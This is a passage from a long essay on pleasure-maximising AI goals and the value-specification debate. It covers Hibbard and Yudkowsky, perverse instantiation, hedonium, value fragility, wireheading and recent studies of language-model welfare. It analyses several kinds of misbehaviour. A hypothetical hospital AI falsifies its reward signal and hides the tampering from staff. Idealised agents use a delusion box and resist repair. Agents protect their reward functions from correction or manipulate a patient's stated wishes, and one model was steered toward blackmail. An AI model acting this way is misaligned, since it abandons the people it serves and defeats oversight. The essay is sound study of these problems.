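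Hibbard complained on a public mailing list that this assumed a poor implementation of his idea. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and no human mistakes a molecular drawing for a happy person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it involves an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

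Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling two things apart with classifying them as intended. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human smile. Any computer can tell two pictures apart by checking whether their pixels match. But whether a picture counts as a good example of happiness depends on which concept the machine has learned, and a set of labelled examples always fits many concepts.

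A black-and-white image two pixels wide and two pixels high can take 16 forms. A concept that sorts such images into "smile" and "not smile" can put each of the 16 in either group, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the images, six remain unlabelled, and 2^6 = 64 concepts still fit the labels. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky does the same calculation for images 256 pixels on each side. There are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts, so no realistic amount of labelling could leave just one. Which of the remaining concepts the machine chooses depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that make a learner generalise one way rather than another. More computing power doesn't by itself make that bias match what the teacher had in mind.

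He illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it performed perfectly on photographs they had kept out of the training set. It then failed the Pentagon's own tests, because all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that the story might not be true, and its details vary. In the version by Dreyfus and Dreyfus that Muehlhauser and Helm quote in a 2012 chapter, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud. The philosopher Colin Allen, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), recalled hearing the story over 25 years earlier and did not find it very enlightening. The story is a parable and can't serve as evidence, but engineers who build classifiers do have to guard against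 that kind of error.

Hibbard's better answer was that people also learn categories from limited examples, and they agree well enough to understand each other. If agreement with people reinforces a machine's classifications, a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do, at least where people agree. They agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being.

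This is a reasonable claim about what a machine can learn, but one difficulty is that people agree about the kinds of cases they have already met. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, whose severe brain damage left Americans divided over whether to withdraw her life support. A machine trained on living and dead bodies from ancient Greece, however well labelled, would not learn how to classify her, because the people labelling them would never have needed to think about such a case. A machine able to rearrange matter could produce many cases that nobody has thought about.

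The other difficulty arises even if the recogniser is perfect, accepting every real human smile and rejecting everything else. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles and then manufacture more faces. Its good behaviour in early tests would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave later. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a machine that understood its situation might even behave well early on to convince its programmers that it had understood them.

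### Agreement, life satisfaction and an admitted error

By the time of the quarrel, Hibbard had revised the scheme in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). He replaced the fixed recogniser with a set of processes that would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. A second set would learn how to act, reinforced by happiness as currently recognised. The machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it didn't sacrifice it for immediate pleasure, and would weigh unhappiness more than happiness. It could also keep counting the dead at the lowest possible happiness, to remove any incentive to kill unhappy people.

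Yudkowsky thought that defining happiness by agreement had the same kind of problem, because it gives the machine a reason to produce agreement, and tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might be enough. He also rejected the idea that a clever machine would notice such a mistake and correct it. An AI is its code, he argued, so it doesn't receive that code as instructions to review.

A third participant, Robin Lee Powell, objected more simply that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and keep them switched on with electrodes. Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which they see in people who are active, love someone, do meaningful work and have intelligent conversations. He cited psychology's distinction between hedonic wellbeing, which is about pleasure, and eudaimonic wellbeing, which is closer to living fully. Powell said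 he objected to the electrodes because he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would be guided only by what made them happy.

Hibbard's reply shifted the dispute from pleasure to a broader idea of happiness. By 2006 the "happiness" in his proposal already included love, meaningful work and conversation, which are not amounts of pleasure, so it covered more than a hedonist would include. His machine would avoid the electrodes only because he no longer defined its goal as pleasure.

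Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that the idea was wrong, but for a different reason from Yudkowsky's. The machine would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot. The people in his new scenario really would be satisfied, so the machine would not be misreading their faces.

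### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, try to generalise the argument. They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If the reader has none, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told.

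The genie is dangerous because of its superpower and its literalness. It can reach its goals by methods that no human would expect, and it responds only to precise specifications, with no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would share both properties, and they work out what it might do under several definitions of pleasure.

The designers might define pleasure by its brain mechanism. Muehlhauser and Helm use an account in which small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that aren't pleasant in themselves. The machine could then apply the most intense gloss to every human sensation, or rebuild people's brains to apply it to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. If the designers instead count any reward signal as pleasure, the machine could make trillions of tiny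 minds, each with its signal set to the highest number it could hold. A goal of minimising human suffering could lead it to kill everyone painlessly.

Muehlhauser and Helm infer from people's dislike of these worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. Hedonists can answer this as they answer the experience machine. The argument also has an internal problem, because Muehlhauser and Helm go on to show that a desire theory leads to nearly the same result. A machine that maximised the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, and this desire would be fulfilled in fact, not only in their imagination. Changing people's desires may be easier than fulfilling them, because human desires are often inconsistent and satisfying one person's can frustrate another's.

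The genie is an argument against any goal that depends on people's states of mind and leaves the machine free to alter them, not just against hedonism. Adding "and people's desires must come true" to a goal of pleasure would not protect anyone from the genie. Muehlhauser and Helm favour using the desires people would have after ideal reflection.

### From smiles to electrodes

Bostrom gives the best-known version of the sequence in *Superintelligence*, as an example of what he calls perverse instantiation, which means satisfying the stated criteria of a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it. If the goal is "make us smile", the machine paralyses human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they then drop the behavioural goal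 and write "make us happy", it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

He adds that the machine might be able to do better than electrodes. It could copy people's minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record a minute of the resulting ecstasy and replay it endlessly at high speed. If the copies still counted as "us", this would produce far more happiness than electrodes in living brains.

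The electrode case differs from the earlier ones in the sequence, although they all look like similar mistakes. A person with a paralysed face may be in agony, which would horrify a hedonist. But if the electrodes really make someone's pleasure centres produce intense, lasting pleasure, a hedonist would say that person has an extremely good life.

Bostrom's hedonium case removes the remaining doubts about measurement. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the resources used. Bostrom supposes that hedonism is the correct moral theory and that a superintelligence does whatever is morally best, in which case it would convert the accessible universe into hedonium. Human brains are probably not the most efficient producers of pleasure, so everyone now alive would probably die in the process.

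Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine sets aside the Milky Way for people and whatever they may become, and turns everything else into hedonium. With about a hundred billion galaxies available, the hedonist gives up roughly one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure. He says he would be inclined to prefer this outcome even if it fell short of what morality required.

The bargain is generous to both sides only if one galaxy is enough to satisfy the critic of hedonism. If the value of knowledge and friendship also grows in proportion to the resources given to them, the critic gives up nearly all of that value. A machine that only maximised pleasure would never accept the bargain, because using the last galaxy too would produce more pleasure. The designers would have to write the exception into its goal before it started.

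### Wrong pleasure and only pleasure

The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky was hard to settle partly because these cases mix two failures. In the first, the designers misdefine pleasure, or the rule for adding it up, and get a result that a hedonist would deplore as much as anyone. In the second, they define pleasure correctly and get exactly what a hedonist would choose. Critics call this a failure because something else of value is missing, but hedonists disagree.

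Yudkowsky had a similar distinction in his own chapter, between "technical failure", where the code doesn't do what its authors think it does, and "philosophical failure", where they have chosen the wrong target. Applied to pleasure, it sorts the cases like this:

| What the machine does | Which failure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces | Pleasure misdefined | Nobody feels anything |
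| Fixes human faces into smiles | Pleasure misdefined | The people may be suffering |
| Makes speakers that chirp agreement | Pleasure misdefined | Nobody feels anything |
| Lets unhappy people die to raise the average | Pleasure misdefined | The rule for adding it up rewards fewer, happier people |
| Runs up the reward signals of trillions of tiny minds | Pleasure misdefined, unless the signals feel good | A signal need not be a feeling |
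| Leaves people's pleasure centres switched on | Only pleasure counts | The people feel wonderful |
| Applies maximum pleasure gloss to lying on the ground | Only pleasure counts | The people feel wonderful |
| Alters people so that they are easily satisfied, as Hibbard feared | Only pleasure counts, if their satisfaction is pleasant | They live contentedly |
| Replays a minute of ecstasy in digital minds | Only pleasure counts, if the minds are conscious | Each replay is felt |
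| Converts the universe to hedonium | Only pleasure counts | The most pleasure possible |

Some items could be sorted differently. Whether leaving the pleasure centres switched on belongs in the lower half depends on whether the stimulation causes pleasure or just craving, which brain research would have to settle. A hedonist who cares about average rather than total happiness would also move the deaths of unhappy people to the lower half.

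The cases in which designers misdefine pleasure show that pleasure is hard to define, as knowledge or friendship would be, but not whether it is the only good. A hedonist can conclude from the smiley faces that the designers need a better theory of pleasure. Only the cases in the lower half of the table bear on whether hedonism is true, and there the argument still relies on the reader's reaction. Those cases repeat the experience machine on a cosmic scale, except that nobody has chosen to enter. Hare's warning about highly unusual cases therefore applies to them too.

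### How much would be lost

Someone who thinks that pleasure isn't the only good may still wonder how bad a future of pure pleasure would be. That depends on how pleasure combines with other goods, which the following example shows. (It is the author's own and doesn't come from any of the writers discussed here.)

A machine has 100 units of resources. Each unit can produce one unit of pleasure, *p*, or one unit of achievement, *a*, so *p* + *a* = 100. A machine whose only goal is pleasure makes *p* = 100 and *a* = 0. Under three possible accounts of total value, the results are:

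| Total value | Best split | Value of the best split | Value of pure pleasure | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(*p* × *a*) | 50 and 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| √*p* + √*a* | 50 and 50 | about 14.1 | 10 | about 71% |
| *p* + *a* | Any | 100 | 100 | 100% |

If value is the square root of the product of pleasure and achievement, each good is worthless without the other, and a machine that produces only pleasure loses all the value. If value is the sum of their square roots, each good is worth having alone but adds less the more of it there is, so the machine keeps most of the value. If value is the sum of the two goods, nothing is lost. Achievement is good in itself on all three accounts, but whether the machine is a catastrophe depends on how the goods combine.

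In the middle case, the loss grows with the number of goods. If there are ten goods instead of two, and each contributes the square root of its amount, maximising pleasure alone achieves only about 32 per cent of the best possible value. The share is one divided by the square root of the number of goods.

If one unit of resources yields 1.1 units of pleasure but only one of achievement, a machine that maximises the simple sum *p* + *a* will produce only pleasure, even though its goal gives achievement equal weight. Designers who want both therefore have to choose how the goal combines them as well as what it includes.

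The claim that a future of pure pleasure would be nearly worthless depends on value being something close to the product of different goods. William MacAskill discusses this idea in the section "Value as the product of factors" in *Better Futures* (2025). Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in that series, describes the view that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value that the best could, while many that seem wonderful fall far short. Multiplying goods together is one way to reach this view.

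A strict product is hard to believe, though, because a contented cow achieves very little and few people think her contentment is worth nothing. The strict hybrid view had the same difficulty with warm baths. A critic can say instead that pleasure alone has some value, but that a great deal of it can't make up for the absence of everything else. This puts the answer between the first two rows.

### Complexity and fragility

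Two broader claims about human values lie behind the warnings. The complexity of value thesis holds that no short description captures what people value. Arbital distinguishes this from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a clever machine could have bad goals. Good goals could still be easy to supply if the right goal were simple, which the complexity thesis denies.

The usual support for the view that pleasure isn't the only good is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes pleasure, life, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, achievement and novelty. A hedonist can reply that the list shows how many things people pursue, but pleasure explains why they are worth pursuing. If that's right, the good is simple even though human desires are complex, but it is still hard to program.

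Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, because it has several dimensions and losing just one can make the whole future worthless. A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Leaving out only the value of consciousness would be just as bad.

Complexity does not entail fragility. Someone can forget an item on a long shopping list and still make dinner, while one wrong digit in a short phone number reaches the wrong person. Yudkowsky believes that value is both complex and fragile. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he concludes that the problem is solvable, though not simply, and that a machine should inherit its values in detail from people and then refine them.

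In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, questioned whether these examples support the general claim. Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely, so they don't show what happens if a machine has all the values but gets each slightly wrong, which seems the more likely result of training on a lot of human data. She observed that a human face is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because it looks terrible without a nose, but that systems trained on pictures of faces very rarely leave out the nose.

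The 100-unit example supports Grace's distinction even on the account most favourable to fragility. If value is the square root of the product of the resources given to each good, leaving out achievement reduces the total to zero. A machine that splits resources 60 to 40 scores about 49 out of a possible 50, a loss of only 2 per cent. At 90 to 10 it still scores 30. The largest losses occur near the point where one good disappears. Grace's argument is therefore less reassuring about an AI with purely hedonistic goals, which leaves out every other good by design.

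The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked for a general argument behind fragility and found none that is airtight. The closest is about extreme optimisation. In familiar situations, scores on a slightly wrong goal and on the right one tend to rise together, as smiles and happiness do. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations, where this correlation may break, and then the highest score on the wrong goal is little evidence of a high score on the right one. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who relies on this argument has to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks.

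He also argues that people's values differ, and would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection. If any small error in a goal makes the future worthless, then a future optimised for one person's values is nearly worthless to someone with different values. He concludes that either value is less fragile than that, or the danger comes from anyone with unlimited power, human or machine.

Carlsmith's remaining worry applies to both hedonists and their critics. Suppose designers tell a machine to maximise "fun" in Yudkowsky's wide sense, and correctly include discovery, friendship, novelty and consciousness. Existing people are unlikely to be the most efficient way of producing that either. A strict maximiser could replace them with minds that have more fun per unit of matter, just as Bostrom's hedonistic machine replaces them with hedonium. Adding more goods to the list would not prevent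 this. A limit on what the machine may do to people, or some special concern for those who already exist, might prevent it, but neither is another good to be maximised.

### Machines that know what happiness means

Hibbard was certain that a capable machine would understand what people meant by happiness. Richard Loosemore developed the point in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which criticises the Golem Genie and similar scenarios. He imagines programmers telling a machine that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip results from a design error. The machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong because its information is incomplete and its concepts are vague. Yet in the doomsday stories it dismisses the programmers' warning and carries out the plan. Loosemore says such a machine follows a doctrine of logical infallibility, which he thinks no superintelligence could hold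 without contradiction.

His argument shows that such a machine should doubt its beliefs, including its belief that the drip maximises pleasure. But if pleasure is its goal, the programmers' distress is no evidence that the plan fails to produce pleasure. The machine would treat their intentions as a correction to its goal only if it had already been built to care about those intentions. Bostrom made this point the same year in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that the machine may understand that the programmers didn't mean electrodes, but its final goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant.

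Loosemore does better on how designers might build that concern in. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. The rewiring story assumes that the machine's goal is to obtain approval, which is different from a requirement to ask first. He also predicted that real AI would consist of networks of small parts that have no clear individual meaning and balance many weak constraints, rather than explicit goals in a logical language. Today's language models are closer to that description than to the Golem Genie.

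Those models have made the dispute less hypothetical. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could judge about as well as most people whether an outcome was good or bad, though he didn't claim that it cared. Developers, he argued, now had a working function that takes a description of an outcome and returns something close to an ordinary human verdict. Earlier writers had treated getting such a function as a large part of the difficulty.

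Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand human values, but thought it would be hard to make it act on them. Bostrom's answer, from 2014, partly supports them. But *Magical Categories* says that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that it is hard to convey categories that no training data can fully define. On that point, the evidence now favours Hibbard more than it did. Training on huge amounts of human writing has conveyed many such categories, and a current model can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person even if its training data included no such face.

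It is less clear how far this helps with the goals of a powerful machine. A model can classify ordinary descriptions correctly but still misclassify the odd ones that a strong optimiser would find while searching for high scores. Designers would also have to make the machine act on the model's classifications. If they succeed, a better grasp of the word "pleasure" should prevent many of the failures that come from misdefining it.

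## Agents whose success is a signal inside themselves

Hibbard's machine and the hedonium maker both aim at what other minds feel. Designers can also build an AI that defines success as one of its own internal states, such as a high reward signal.

### A patient and a signal

A reward maximiser is an agent that takes whichever action it expects to bring the highest reward signal. If *r* is the signal it will receive, it scores an action *a* by

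V(a) = Σ P(r | a) × r

A world-directed agent has a utility function U over states of the world *w* and maximises expected utility, EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w). The reward maximiser's sum includes only inputs the agent receives, while *w* includes facts the agent may never observe.

Suppose a hospital AI can treat a patient, who then recovers with probability 0.9. A monitor sends the AI a signal of 1 if she recovers and 0 if she doesn't. The AI has also found a way to fix the signal at 1 itself, but this doesn't help the patient, who won't recover without treatment. Let U be 1 if she recovers and 0 otherwise.

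| | Treat the patient | Set the signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward maximiser** | 0.9 | 1 |
| **World-directed agent** | 0.9 | 0 |

The reward maximiser sets the signal, and the world-directed agent treats the patient. They agree on every fact, so the reward maximiser isn't deceived and can predict that the patient will stay ill. Researchers call its behaviour wireheading, which means raising a pleasure or reward signal directly instead of achieving what the designers meant the signal to track.

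Making the AI a better doctor would hardly help, since even 0.99 is less than the 1 it can get by setting the signal itself. Letting the AI both set the signal and treat the patient wouldn't help either, because once the signal is set to 1, treatment adds nothing to it. If treatment takes even slight effort, the AI has a reason to skip it.

Supervision works for a while. If the staff catch the tampering with probability *q* and then send 0, setting the signal has an expected value of 1 − *q*, so the AI treats the patient as long as *q* is above 0.1. An AI that slowly got better at hiding its tampering would keep treating the patient until *q* fell below 0.1. Soares (2015) makes the general point in a footnote to *The Value Learning Problem* that such a system behaves as intended only until it can gain decisive control over its reward channel. He concludes that designers have to specify goals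 as outcomes, not as rewards that depend on observations.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would take such a shortcut. Their agents are idealised learners with unlimited computing power that consider every computable environment consistent with what they have observed. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. At each step the agent sends both an ordinary action and a program for the box to run, so it can give itself any input it likes.

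| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to make every reward 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
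| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let *p* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and *m* the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box has an expected reward of at least *p*, because a working box delivers a reward of 1. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *m*). This threshold is about 0.67 when *m* is 0.5 and about 0.91 when *m* is 0.9, so doing well in the real world delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

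The goal-seeking agent is vulnerable to the delusion box even though it has a goal and not just a reward, because its goal is a condition on its observations, and the box can supply those. Suppose one false observation would satisfy the goal, while achieving it honestly takes at least five actions. The agent halves the value of success for each further step of delay, so by Ring and Orseau's bound it uses the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 16 chance that it has one. A hospital AI whose goal is to see a healthy patient on its screen has the same weakness.

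Only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the world, because it gains utility when an observation rules out environments it had thought possible, and it learns little from a sequence it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argued this for an idealised agent that already knows its true environment, and they expected the learning version to behave similarly. They presented most of their results as arguments rather than proofs.

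So an agent can have a standard that concerns only its own information and still stay in contact with reality. That doesn't make the standard a good one for a hospital, because a knowledge-seeker would care about the patient's recovery only for what it could learn, and it might learn more if she got worse in an unusual way.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can lose that reward only if something changes its code. Under simplified conditions, the best such agent acts exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. It also still observes its surroundings accurately, because it has to falsify only the reward. A year later, Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that a reward maximiser might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect its own hardware. But Ring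 and Orseau's result applies to agents that do take account of their own code. Such an agent wouldn't necessarily be harmless after wireheading, since anyone planning to repair it would threaten its reward.

### Designs that look past the signal

One remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. Hibbard worked on this after giving up his happiness scheme. The agent would use its observations to estimate whether the patient is really well, and would see that tampering with its inputs doesn't cure her. The notes *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concede that this requires an accurate model, but point out that a bad model will lead to simpler disasters anyway, as when a man shoots himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

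An accurate model of the world isn't enough if the agent's goal doesn't correspond to anything in that model. Soares imagines programmers who want a machine to make diamond, which they define by the bonds between carbon atoms. The machine later adopts a better physics that describes the world in protons, neutrons and electrons. Its model has improved, but the goal may no longer match anything in it.

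Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proposed that an agent should judge future outcomes by its current reward function, not the one it will have later. If the hospital AI considers rewriting its function so that everything scores 1, it judges that future by its current function, which gives 0 to an untreated patient. For this to work, the agent must be able to apply its current function to imagined futures, and the function must depend on the patient's health. If the function depends on the monitor's reading instead, the AI can falsify the reading without changing the function.

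The design can also give the agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in the reward function, because a future in which they correct it may score badly by the current function. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current function would stay in force, so it gains nothing by protecting the function from change.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the designers' uncertainty. The agent gets a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that says how probable each one is, given the history *h* of its actions and observations:

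V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

The outer sum runs over possible histories and the inner sum over utility functions. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains that this agent doesn't wirehead in the usual way because its utility function changes through an abstract calculation, not through a physical channel that the agent could take control of. The probability rule determines which actions and observations can change the utility function.

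The AI's incentives then depend on the rule for deciding what the patient wants. Suppose, for illustration, that she wants either a risky cure (probability 0.6) or comfortable care (0.4), and that the cure works half the time while comfortable care always succeeds. If the AI asks her and does what she says, it expects to score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If it can talk her into saying "comfort", and the rule counts whatever she says as what she wants, it expects to score 1. Armstrong (2015) studies this kind of manipulation in *Motivated Value Selection*. He reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but cautions that this requirement may be too restrictive, because nobody yet knew how to make general agents of this kind.

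A machine that learns values may also stop itself from learning more. Soares points out that a machine that currently gives a high rating to happy-looking puppets may predict that more training data would lower that rating. If it can remove the part of itself that learns values, removing it would score better by its current ratings.

These designs all define success by the state of the world rather than a signal inside the agent. Designers could still make human pleasure the only thing in the utility function, so a hedonist has as much reason as anyone to want these designs to work.

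### What reward does in training

In the hospital case, the AI aims at its signal by stipulation. The AI researcher Alex Turner, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), objected to the assumption that training a system with reward will produce such an agent. In most reinforcement learning, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations came just before it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so it may develop habits concerning them and no interest in the reward itself. Training would strengthen a tendency to seize the button that delivers its reward only if the robot happened to seize it during training. Turner claims only that systems don't automatically come to aim at reward, so some still might.

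A reward signal does not have to be pleasant. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that the reward used to train a language model is external to the model. The reward updates the model's weights directly, and the model does not have to represent it.

In one experiment he reviews, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to navigate a maze whose tiles were marked with emojis. One emoji gave a positive reward, another gave a negative one, and ordinary tiles carried a tiny penalty. The researchers then compared the model's internal activity on runs that ended well and runs that ended badly, and found that the two lay near opposite ends of a single line. Activity along this line also tracked success on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics problems. When they pushed the activity towards the bad end, the model became less confident in its answers, kept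 interrupting its reasoning with doubts, and refused more requests.

The same push had the same effects on copies of the model that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues inferred that the line existed before the training and that the training connected the maze to it. They interpret the line as a running estimate of the system's success by its own goals.

So a language model can contain something like a success gauge, but that is not yet evidence that it acts in order to move the gauge. A chess player can keep track of her position without playing for the feeling of being ahead. Williams adds that Han and colleagues present no evidence that the model uses the gauge to revise its later choices. The closest thing to wireheading would be a model that changed its own internal state without changing the outside situation, as a person does with a painkiller. None of the three main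 studies Williams reviews tested for this.

### Promised pain and pleasure

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that set success directly against feelings, though the feelings were only described in words. The experiment adapted a method from animal research. Live Science's *Scientists propose making AI suffer to see if it's sentient* describes a study in which crabs put up with stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one. Biologists treat such trade-offs as some evidence that an animal feels pain.

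The researchers asked each model to choose 1, 2 or 3, told it that it would get that many points, and instructed it to maximise its points. In one version they said that choosing 3 would also cause the model momentary pain, and in the other that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. They varied the intensity on a ten-step numerical scale and on an eight-step verbal scale, which for pain ran from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each prompt 50 times. Without any pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

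The models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. A "trade-off" in this table means that most responses switched away from 3 once the promised feeling became intense enough.

| Model | Promised pain | Promised pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Trade-off on both scales, with a lapse at "excruciating" | Trade-off on both scales |
| GPT-4o | Trade-off on the numerical scale | Trade-off on both scales, with a lapse at "exhilarating" |
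| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trade-off on both scales | Nearly always took the points |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at every level | Trade-off on the verbal scale |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | Avoided pain at every level | Nearly always took the points |
| Claude 3 Opus | Avoided pain at every level, sometimes by refusing to play | Often refused to play for intense pleasure |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | Some sensitivity on the numerical scale | Some sensitivity on the numerical scale |
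| LLaMA 3.1-8b | Slight sensitivity, with many poor choices | Slight sensitivity, with many poor choices |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra step of pain on the numerical scale cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94%. Claude 3 Opus refused in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and in one refusal it wrote that it didn't want to appear to endorse addictive substances. Yudkowsky also turned down a pill, but the model probably refused because of its safety training. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training also explains why some models avoided even the mildest pain, and they suspect that training in helpfulness explains why others always took the points.

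The trade-offs suggest that some models have a graded representation of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. But a model might use this representation merely to imitate human choices, and the researchers did not present the game as a test for sentience. The game also differs from the hospital case, where a reward maximiser that sets its own signal does receive a higher signal. A model that gave up a point for pleasure received nothing in return, because the pleasure existed only as a sentence in the prompt.

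### Measuring functional wellbeing

Later studies have tested more than a model's response to one sentence. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when moving through a virtual environment or choosing topics of conversation, including when choices had costs or rewards. What models said often matched what they did, more closely in some models than in others. Small changes in the set-up altered the responses, and Tagliabue and Dung remain unsure whether they measured welfare.

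The largest study is *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They studied "functional wellbeing", the extent to which a system behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. They gave each model pairs of conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. From these choices they calculated a score for each kind of conversation, with zero separating good from bad. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to get round the model's safety rules −1.63.

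Models also rated single conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings had a moderate average correlation of 0.47 with the scores from the choices, and the correlation was stronger in larger models. When Ren and colleagues gave models a command that ended the conversation, the models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. Fortune (2026) reported this as models trying to end conversations that make them miserable. Williams is more cautious because the pattern was much stronger in some models than in others and has another possible explanation. Training teaches models which requests are inappropriate, and that judgement could lead them both to leave a conversation and to call it sad.

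Ren and colleagues also produced something close to Stock's pill. They optimised texts and images to score as high as possible and called them "euphorics". One text describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, a cup of tea and a loved one's hand. In contrived hypothetical choices, models preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life. If a developer made this score the model's goal, the model could succeed without helping anyone. But a language model has no body, so it is odd that a description of grass under bare feet scores so highly. The scores look more like a model of what people enjoy than evidence of what is good for a language model.

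Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotions. Williams stresses that the same patterns appear whether the emotion belongs to the AI assistant, the user or a character in a story, so they may represent beliefs about emotions rather than the model's own emotions. In a test, strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the behaviour evidently didn't depend on pleasantness alone.

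Gilg and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding an internal value that drives choices. They found a direction in a model's activity that tracked which tasks the model preferred, and by adjusting that direction they could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. This worked in Gemma-3-27B but not in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged. Williams concludes that nobody has yet established or ruled out functional pleasure or pain in language models.

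*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should monitor such states anyway, because they influence what models do. It proposes attributing functional welfare only if several measures agree and the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If developers have fine-tuned a model to shift its welfare, the tuned model should also differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. This helps to separate a lasting change in the model from a passing response to its prompt.

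### Fulfilled desires without feelings

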